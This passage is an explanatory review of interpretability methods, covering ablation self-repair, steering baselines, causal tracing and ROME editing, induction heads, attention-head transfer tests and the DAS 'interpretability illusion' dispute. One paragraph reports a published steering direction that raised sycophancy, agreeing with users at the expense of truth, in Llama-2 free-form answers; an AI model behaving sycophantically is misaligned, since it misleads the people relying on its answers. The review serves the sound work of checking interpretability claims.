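change in logit = −2.0 + 2.3 = +0.3

Removing a head that supports the answer has made the answer more likely. A researcher who looked only at the +0.3 might wrongly conclude that the head suppresses the answer.

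Measuring the direct and total effects separately resolves the conflict. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds all later components at their original values and removes only the head's own contribution to the output, which lowers the logit by 2.0. To measure the total effect, the researcher removes the head and lets the later components recompute, which raises the logit by 0.3. The head therefore adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, even though the model can produce the answer without it. Removing the head and its backups together would lower the logit by the full 2.0 and show that the backups explain the difference between the two measurements.

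Compensation of this kind is common, though usually weaker than in the example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer could compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. The same study found that late MLP layers reduce the probability of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may suppress it less, which would offset part of the drop without any backup head.

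*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the gap between direct and total effects for individual heads in several models. It focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, because measurements on other tokens would have been mostly noise. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so ablating them still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits. Self-repair should therefore shrink an effect more often than reverse it. Researchers can't reliably infer from a small total effect that a head does nothing, or from a large direct effect that the model would fail without it.

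### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers studied backup causes long before interpretability researchers did. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives, stopping Suzy wouldn't have saved the bottle. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses this example to illustrate preemption, where one cause acts and keeps another from acting, and counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of it. If the two rocks arrive together, the bottle's breaking is overdetermined, and, as with the OR gate, a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

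Something similar could happen in a network if two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Suppose each adds 1.0 to the activation of a neuron that cannot go above 1.1. With both active, the third neuron is at 1.1, and removing either one lowers it by only 0.1. A researcher who keeps only components with effects above 0.2 would discard both, although removing them together would lower the third neuron's activation by 1.1.

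Preemption is the easier problem, because a researcher can ablate the known cause and look for what takes over. With overdetermination, there is no known cause to start from, and testing every combination of components is impossible in practice. Mueller suggests searching greedily over sets of components, using more varied data, and injecting a component's activation where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it where it is active. Injection, like denoising, can reveal a component that is sufficient but not necessary.

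How much this matters in large language models is less certain. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in one, and that multiple causes usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. But Mueller argues that missing even a few components in such a large search could matter, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds. A single ablation that has no effect therefore doesn't establish whether the component contributes.

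A cause can also affect one step in a chain without affecting the final outcome. When a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder causes the ducking and the ducking saves the hiker. But the boulder doesn't save the hiker, who would have survived without it. Likewise, if component A changes B and B changes the output, A may still have almost no effect on the output, because it may also trigger something that cancels B's contribution. A circuit diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output supports a claim about each arrow, but showing that A drives the behaviour requires changing A and measuring the output.

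The opposite mistake is to keep only components that affect the output. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. It contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller reran the same search with the feature's activation as the target and found features for individual numbers, then features for lists of numbers in any order, then features for increasing sequences. The original circuit was incomplete because its discoverers had chosen to measure effects on the final logit difference.

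### Averages that hide opposite signs

If an intervention raises the logit difference by 1.0 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1.2 on 40, its average effect is (60 × 1.0 − 40 × 1.2) / 100 = +0.12. The intervention helps substantially on most prompts and harms each of the others even more, so "the intervention helps slightly" isn't true of any of the 100 prompts.

Miller and colleagues found a milder version of this in the IOI circuit. Scores were consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can arise simply because the full model barely favours either name, which makes the denominator close to zero. But outliers don't affect the middle half, so much of the spread is real. The circuit reproduces the full model's preference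 on average, but not on many individual prompts.

The size of an effect can also depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating each percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues used the other order on the IOI circuit, the score was substantially higher.

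Steering has the same weakness. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues showing that a steering vector's effect depends on the input and can depend on spurious features of it. A claim that a vector "increases" some behaviour is incomplete unless the researcher also reports the share of examples in which the behaviour decreased.

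### Answer formats

Gao and colleagues' experiments show how a strong steering effect can apparently disappear when the answer options get new letters. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. A cook is expected to prepare food on a boat, while an engineer who does so may be breaking a taboo. The prompts offered A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. For each pair of labels, the researchers used the difference between the average activations just before the answer as a steering direction. They then kept each direction fixed, changed which letter stood for which label, and steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

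They measured how much steering changed the intended label's score relative to the score of the label it steered away from, then subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. Dividing this difference by the spread across examples gave a standardized effect of 4.94 with the original letters and −0.00 when A and C were swapped. The effect was 5.49 with the words themselves as answers and 4.71 with invented codewords.

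Steering still had an effect after A and C were swapped, even though the average push towards the intended meaning was about zero. On the unstandardized scale, that push fell from 4.63 with the original letters to 0.02 after the swap, but the push towards the letter that had originally stood for the intended label was still 3.19. These two measures are exact opposites when steering from taboo to expected, because moving towards "expected" means raising C relative to A before the swap and A relative to C after it. The measures need not conflict for the other two pairs of labels, which involve B. The average of zero therefore combines positive and negative effects. Of the 12 combinations of model and label pair, 6 to 8 were positive, depending on the random vector used for comparison.

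Further tests supported the explanation that the direction mainly tracks letters. In all four models, its effect depended more on an option's letter than on the option's row. When Gao and colleagues took the direction from the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. They also isolated the part of the direction that most directly changes the letters' scores. This part had 15.4% of the direction's squared length and retained 96.3% of the letter effect.

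The large effects with words and codewords suggest that the steering direction has some connection to meaning as well as to letters, though the letters usually have the larger effect when the two conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B, meaning had the larger effect, as it did on average across the models on a different dataset of social judgements. Gao and colleagues also improved the direction by averaging directions built under all six assignments of letters and rescaling the result to the original length. This cut the gain in the original format from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised the gain with direct words from 2.85 to 3.91.

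The measured effect of a steering direction can have opposite signs in multiple-choice and free-form tests. Gao and colleagues tested a published direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, in two Llama-2 models. It lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised the sycophancy of free-form answers by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. The two tests used different scales and steering strengths, and the multiple-choice drop was clear only in the larger model, so this is stronger evidence that the formats disagree than that the effect truly reverses. A published direction for refusal strongly raised the multiple-choice score without making refusals more likely in free-form answers. In each case the original score was real, but the claim that the direction controls the behaviour needed support from a second format.

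### Random directions that change the behaviour

Subtracting a random direction's effect, as Gao and colleagues did, is easy to interpret when that effect is close to zero. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a random direction whose effect was far from zero. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be "social", meaning that it would change the relations between characters, and used the probe's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote. They measured the share of each story's events that were social, with 100 stories per condition.

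| Strength | Comparison | Steering towards social events | Steering away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No steering | +3.60 | −13.69 |
| 8 | Random direction | +6.65 | −10.64 |
| 16 | No steering | +17.13 | −24.36 |
| 16 | Random direction | +23.70 | −17.78 |
| 32 | No steering | +26.07 | −32.70 |
| 32 | Random direction | +33.88 | −24.88 |

Effects are in percentage points, and strengths are multiples of how much activations normally vary along the probe direction. The random direction lowered the social share by 6.58 points at strength 16 and by 7.81 at strength 32. The main results have the same sign whether they are compared with no steering or with the random direction, but their sizes differ. At strength 16, pushing away from social events looks stronger by about 7 points when compared with no steering, but pushing towards them is stronger by about 6 points when compared with the random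 direction. At strength 8, the upward effect is statistically distinguishable from the random direction's but not from zero.

Neither comparison is the correct one for every purpose. Someone who wants more social stories should compare with no steering. Someone who claims specificity needs the random direction. Jung and colleagues tested only one, perpendicular to the probe's, so 6.58 points is a poor estimate of the disturbance that any push would cause. The two steering directions offer another estimate. If the disturbance is the same for both, half their sum gives it and half their difference gives the effect that depends on direction:

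disturbance = (17.13 − 24.36) / 2 ≈ −3.6

directional effect = (17.13 + 24.36) / 2 ≈ 20.7

By this estimate, too, most of the effect at strength 16 depends on the direction. So the finding that steering moves the social share both ways in OLMo still holds, but reporting the size of each shift without its baseline is incomplete. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, both steering directions lowered the social share at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated. If Jung and colleagues had tested only the direction meant to lower the share, the drop could have looked like successful control.

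Whether a random direction is neutral also depends on the measure. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, random vectors confined to the part of the activation space that most affects the answer letters changed the overall probabilities of the options almost as much as the matching part of the steering direction did. The changes were 0.091 and 0.103 on a measure of the distance between distributions, so by this measure the steering direction looks barely different from noise. But the random vectors pushed the answer towards the original letter by only 0.009, against 0.207 for the matching part of the steering direction, an effect 23 times larger.

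## Which claims about where a model stores or computes something were narrowed by later tests?

Later tests of factual recall, in-context learning and attention-head roles have mostly overturned what researchers expected to follow from finding that a component matters for a behaviour. The claims about which components matter have held up better. For example, a researcher who learns where a model recalls a fact might expect to change the fact by editing the weights there. If the edit works no better there than elsewhere, that expectation was wrong, but the model may still recall the fact there.

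### Factual recall in the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to investigate where the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped it from answering "Seattle". They then restored the activations from the run without noise, one place at a time.

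Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

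They tested this by writing new facts into the model with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. The key is the activation the subject produces, and the researchers search for a value that makes the model give the new answer. In simplified form, the edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, while any input perpendicular to k gives the same output as before. The full method also adjusts for how keys usually vary, to disturb other memories less. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts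 best when made around layer 18, close to the layers tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly. Researchers usually edit this model in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work better on facts that tracing places at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing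 result raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it appears. ROME achieved 99% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the variance explained by layer is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left tracing little to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even when they made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

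Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, which is a different question from where an edit will work, since an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They therefore don't conclude that tracing found the wrong place. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, so successful edits at several middle layers don't contradict them. But the results weaken the case for using edits to confirm tracing, because edits also worked at layers where tracing had not placed the fact. The evidence for the token position held up better than the evidence for the layer. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, though they would like that checked for individual facts too.

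Wang and Veitch (2025) generalized the objection to editing in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated a published experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Probes had identified the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and steering at those heads made the model more truthful. Steering at 16 random heads, in 16 separate draws, worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The localization claim therefore appears to pass a specificity control.

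The steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head on which the probe did badly would also get a noisy vector, which alone might make it steer badly. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, raising the probability of true answers relative to false ones. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 matched the full fine-tuning, though none of those 5 had high probe accuracy.

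An edit trained in this way shows that a researcher can write a behaviour into the model at that location. It can succeed anywhere that later layers will use what it writes, whatever the location was doing before. The same objection applies to ROME, which also searches for the value it inserts, although Wang and Veitch did not test factual recall or MLP layers. They conclude that successful edits cannot, by themselves, be evidence of localization. One counterexample is enough to show that success doesn't prove localization, but one behaviour in one model can't show whether edits are equally uninformative for other behaviours. The 16 chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be special in some way that doesn't affect the text the model generates.

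Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers. They found these neurons with a gradient-based score and showed that setting them to zero made the right answer less likely while leaving other tokens mostly unaffected. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and found one neuron in BERT for the two singular words and another for the two plural ones. Suppressing these neurons shifted the words' probabilities, much as Dai and colleagues had seen with facts.

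This result shows that passing the test is weak evidence that a neuron stores knowledge, because neurons for grammatical number pass it too. It doesn't show that the original neurons were unimportant for facts. Niu and colleagues also found that editing the neurons seldom changed which answer the model ranked first. Meng and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-2 XL. After edits with their version of the neuron method, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

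Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carry over to the reverse of a fact and to synonyms, as they should if the model knows the fact. A model edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, and a model that knows dentists treat toothache should know that they treat tooth pain. ROME failed both tests. Meng and colleagues had already listed the first failure as a limitation, because a fact and its reverse need separate edits. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that the knowledge-neuron account is an oversimplification at best. Their tests are evidence mainly against calling what the layers store "knowledge", and much weaker evidence against the finding that MLP layers help produce the answer.

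The original claim still holds in a narrower form. In the GPT models tested, early and middle MLP layers help to recall a fact while the model processes the last token of the subject. The evidence does not establish that these layers are the best place to change a particular fact, or that the model stores the fact only there. Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them. The ROME paper still describes its editing results as confirming that middle layers store facts.

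### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model may continue with "Cairo". Induction heads are a simple explanation for part of this ability. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next.

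Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads appeared abruptly during training, just as this score improved sharply. In small models without MLP layers, the researchers also ablated heads one at a time. For most of the other heads, ablation raised the score. The score can rise without any improvement in the model, because a damaged model predicts ordinary text worse, which leaves more tokens for the context to help with.

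Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for larger models with MLP layers, and they presented their claim about large models as a hypothesis. Later papers often cite the hypothesis without mentioning this difference in evidence.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent the task shown in the examples. The two groups overlap little, but heads in each group tend to score fairly high on the measure used to identify the other, so ablating the top heads of one kind also removes some of the other kind's function. To separate them, Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads in the top 2% by induction score when ablating the top function-vector heads, and did the reverse for induction heads. Ablating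 function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples) more than ablating induction heads did.

That comparison used fully trained models, and induction heads could still matter earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads looked like induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads. Induction heads might therefore be a necessary step towards function-vector heads, which ablating a fully trained model cannot test.

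Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by changing the training. In their method, HAPAX, errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted don't count towards the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. If "the Dursleys" appears twice in a text, for example, the second "Dursleys" doesn't count. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one with HAPAX and one in the ordinary way.

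On a copying test that required continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% on a standard measure of induction-like attention, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. At that stage, the control model copied correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't explain the loss of copying.

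They then gave both models 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the input. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples, so a second version of the test left out every example with that answer.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
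| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The figures are average accuracies in percent. On the standard test, 22 tasks showed a statistically significant difference, with 13 favouring HAPAX and 9 favouring the ordinary model. With the answer excluded, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28 tasks. The paper's November 2025 version had reported significant improvements on 13 of 21 tasks. HAPAX's average on the standard test is slightly lower than the ordinary model's, so either count of 13 is misleading when quoted alone. The current version, which the project page lists for the EMNLP 2026 conference, claims only that abstractive abilities can still emerge and that their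 link to induction heads is weaker than researchers had thought.

The 26 wins also need some discounting. HAPAX drops every token that repeats an earlier pair, so copying what came next last time would give the wrong answer on the tokens that still count. Training therefore rewards the model for avoiding earlier continuations. Six of its ten most induction-like heads made the copied token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. When the test excludes the right answer from the examples, every answer the model has just seen is wrong, so avoiding those answers helps even if the model hasn't understood the task. This could also explain why HAPAX's accuracy on the sentence-level tasks nearly doubled when the answer was excluded.

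Even so, in the standard test the model kept most of its abstractive ability after losing most of its copying ability. Both models also began to acquire abstractive ability at about the same point in training. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored near-copies such as the same word with a leading space, cut copying accuracy by 89% and did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of 24 tasks with significant differences. But it ignored over half of all tokens, so it may also have lost useful training.

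The experiment also helps explain why the original evidence looked so strong. HAPAX models got worse during training on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, even though they were learning abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly. The jump reported in 2022 was real, but it mostly reflected copying, which is very useful in ordinary text because so much of it repeats.

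The evidence still supports the claims that induction heads copy and that copying accounts for much of the improvement in prediction later in a text. It counts against extending these claims to tasks like naming Egypt's capital. HAPAX didn't remove induction heads entirely, so it can't show that a model could learn such tasks without them. The main comparison used one run of each kind, but two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Olsson and colleagues had little to withdraw, because they had offered the broad claim as a hypothesis and said which part of the evidence was weak.

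### Attention heads that don't carry their computation elsewhere

In the third case, Quirke found the heads and then tested the limits of the claim about them. In a paper posted in June 2026 and revised that August, Quirke examined whether a head that passes the tests of necessity, decodability and repair also holds the requested computation in a form that works in another prompt. Several heads did not, including the clock-arithmetic head described earlier.

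Quirke tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of question: arithmetic, dates, times, number comparison and digit properties. A typical test uses two prompts, one for the largest of four numbers and one for the smallest of the same four. If a head carries the instruction "largest", copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should make the largest number a more likely answer.

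Besides the same-operation control described earlier, Quirke used a same-answer control, in which the source prompt asked for a different operation with the same answer. This tested whether the patch had carried over only the answer. Quirke also patched a prompt's own activation back into the same prompt, which should change nothing, and used random patches of matching size.

| Model and task | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
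|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.82 | +1.209, but the control moved more |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons (first head) | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons (second head) | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 0.95 | Positive, but the control moved similarly |

The difference between repair and transfer is clearest in the Llama and Mistral results. Restoring the Mistral date head repaired all the damage caused by removing it, but pasting its activation into the opposite question had almost no effect. The head helps the model process a question about dates, but the transfer test gave no evidence that it determines whether the model looks for the earlier or later date.

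Quirke also narrowed the role attributed to one head in Qwen. Ablating the five heads selected for arithmetic lowered the right answer's log-probability by 0.364 on arithmetic questions and by at most 0.051 on other kinds, which looks specific to arithmetic. Ablation caused new wrong answers on 11 of 120 arithmetic prompts (9.2%), but the rate on the worst-affected control questions was 10.0%. Most of the effect came from one head, and restoring it repaired the damage at the answer positions but not at the question positions. Quirke now describes this head as supporting the answer locally, with no special role in choosing an arithmetic operation.

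Quirke also ran two positive controls. The first used a function vector, a direction already known to represent a task. Adding it to prompts that didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero. The head experiments all required overriding an instruction, so the first control doesn't show that they could have worked.

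For the second control, Quirke trained a two-layer model to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model stored the chosen operation in a compact state in its residual stream. Changing that state raised the rate at which the model followed the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, while the most effective control of equal size reached 0.33. The other two runs formed no strong state of this kind, and Quirke counts them as inconclusive. The first run shows that changing the residual stream can override an instruction, at least in a toy model, but no control showed that changing attention heads can do so in a real language model.

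Quirke also tried problems with two steps, such as (a + b) × c, in case the model represents an operation more explicitly when it has to combine two. A probe could easily tell addition from subtraction in Qwen's activations, but steering along that difference produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials in either direction. Quirke had set a 30% success rate in advance as the reference effect size. If that were the true rate, the chance of no successes in 32 trials would be 0.7³², or about 1 in 90,000. This rules out a large effect for that direction at that layer, but a small effect or a state spread over several components remains possible.

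The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task from fixed templates. Quirke tested selected heads and didn't look for an equivalent state in MLP layers, other residual-stream directions or larger groups of heads. The claim that these heads matter to the behaviour still stands for most of them. The experiments don't establish that the heads carry a portable operation, and Quirke explicitly says they don't rule one out elsewhere in the model.

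## What happens when the critique is itself disputed?

Hase and colleagues found that researchers could edit a fact in layers where causal tracing had not located it, but they didn't show how such edits work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, as part of a wider critique. They argued that changing an activation along a single direction can affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A researcher who then concludes that the model stores a feature along that direction is misled by what they call an "interpretability illusion". Two months later, several developers of the method that Makelov and colleagues had tested responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reproduced one of the main results but rejected the word "illusion".

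### Patching one direction

Activation patching normally replaces a component's whole activation. A researcher who thinks a feature occupies a single direction can instead replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. Call the activation in the run to be changed (the base) h, the activation that supplies the new value (the source) h′, and the direction v, a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

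h + (h′·v − h·v)v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v. The formula replaces h's value along v with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, with a variable such as "which of the two names came first". For each pair of prompts, the algorithm gives the answer that the model should produce if this variable took its value from the source prompt. DAS patches along a trial direction, compares the model's output with that answer, and adjusts the direction to bring the two closer. The full method learns a rotation of the whole activation space, so it can also find sets of directions. Researchers then patch new pairs of prompts and measure how often the model gives the algorithm's answer, which is called the interchange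 intervention accuracy (IIA).

The training depends only on the model's output after the patch, so it can't distinguish a direction the model uses from one that affects the output only when patched.

### The illusion in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the feature, but later layers ignore it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. The base is (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0), and the researcher patches along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two projections are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

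(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output has moved from 0 to 1 through a coordinate that never varied in normal data. Swapping the base and source gives (0, −1), so the output now seems to follow the feature. Simpler patches have no effect at all:

| Patch | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
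| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". The patch reads a difference from the disconnected coordinate and writes part of it into the dormant one.

They expect this situation to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, along which the hidden activations vary with the input but don't affect the layer's output. The matrix can also produce any output, given the right hidden activations. An MLP layer that sits between two components exchanging a feature through the residual stream is therefore likely to have both ingredients, even if it plays no part in the exchange.

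### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for the signal about the repeated name's position that the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers. They searched at the last word, in both the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, which they didn't expect to matter. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model favour the wrong name.

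They measured the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. They also split each direction into a connected part, which can affect the output, and a disconnected part, then patched along each separately.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
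| MLP, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results match the two-dimensional example. Patching along the direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it disappears without the disconnected part. Patching the whole activation slightly favors the correct name. Overfitting to particular names or sentences is unlikely to explain these results, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

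As a further control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the direction from the trained MLP had. An effective direction can therefore exist because of the layer's position in the network, regardless of what the layer has learned.

The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads were also the only heads whose contributions along this direction depended on the order of the names. DAS had found this direction too, so the critique limits what researchers may conclude from the method's success but does not rule out using the method.

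To study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, for example to make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but patching only the connected part of each direction, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

This result connects to the ROME method for editing facts. If W is the MLP's output matrix, patching along v changes the layer's output by

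(h′·v − h·v)Wv

which is the fixed vector Wv multiplied by a number. A ROME edit also adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the activation. Makelov and colleagues proved that every one-direction patch in an MLP layer has a matching edit of this kind, with the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. Going the other way, they closely approximated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

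ROME can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

### What the reply accepts and disputes

Wu and colleagues accept the algebra and agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers. They also repeated the IOI experiment and got similar results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

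Wu and colleagues' main objection is that a direction can be partly disconnected and still describe the model well. The directions in which inputs make activations vary need not match the directions that later layers read, so a representation spread over many neurons will usually have a part that later layers don't use. They regard this as an ordinary fact about the geometry of neural networks that interpretability methods should be able to find.

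They support the objection with a small network that Makelov and colleagues built to demonstrate the illusion. For an input x, its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x and the third number carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third number gives an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 5, but the change comes through the dormant second number.

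Wu and colleagues then applied the test for illusions to the third number, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the real carrier. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains. The direction therefore appears to fail the test, even though both sides consider it genuine.

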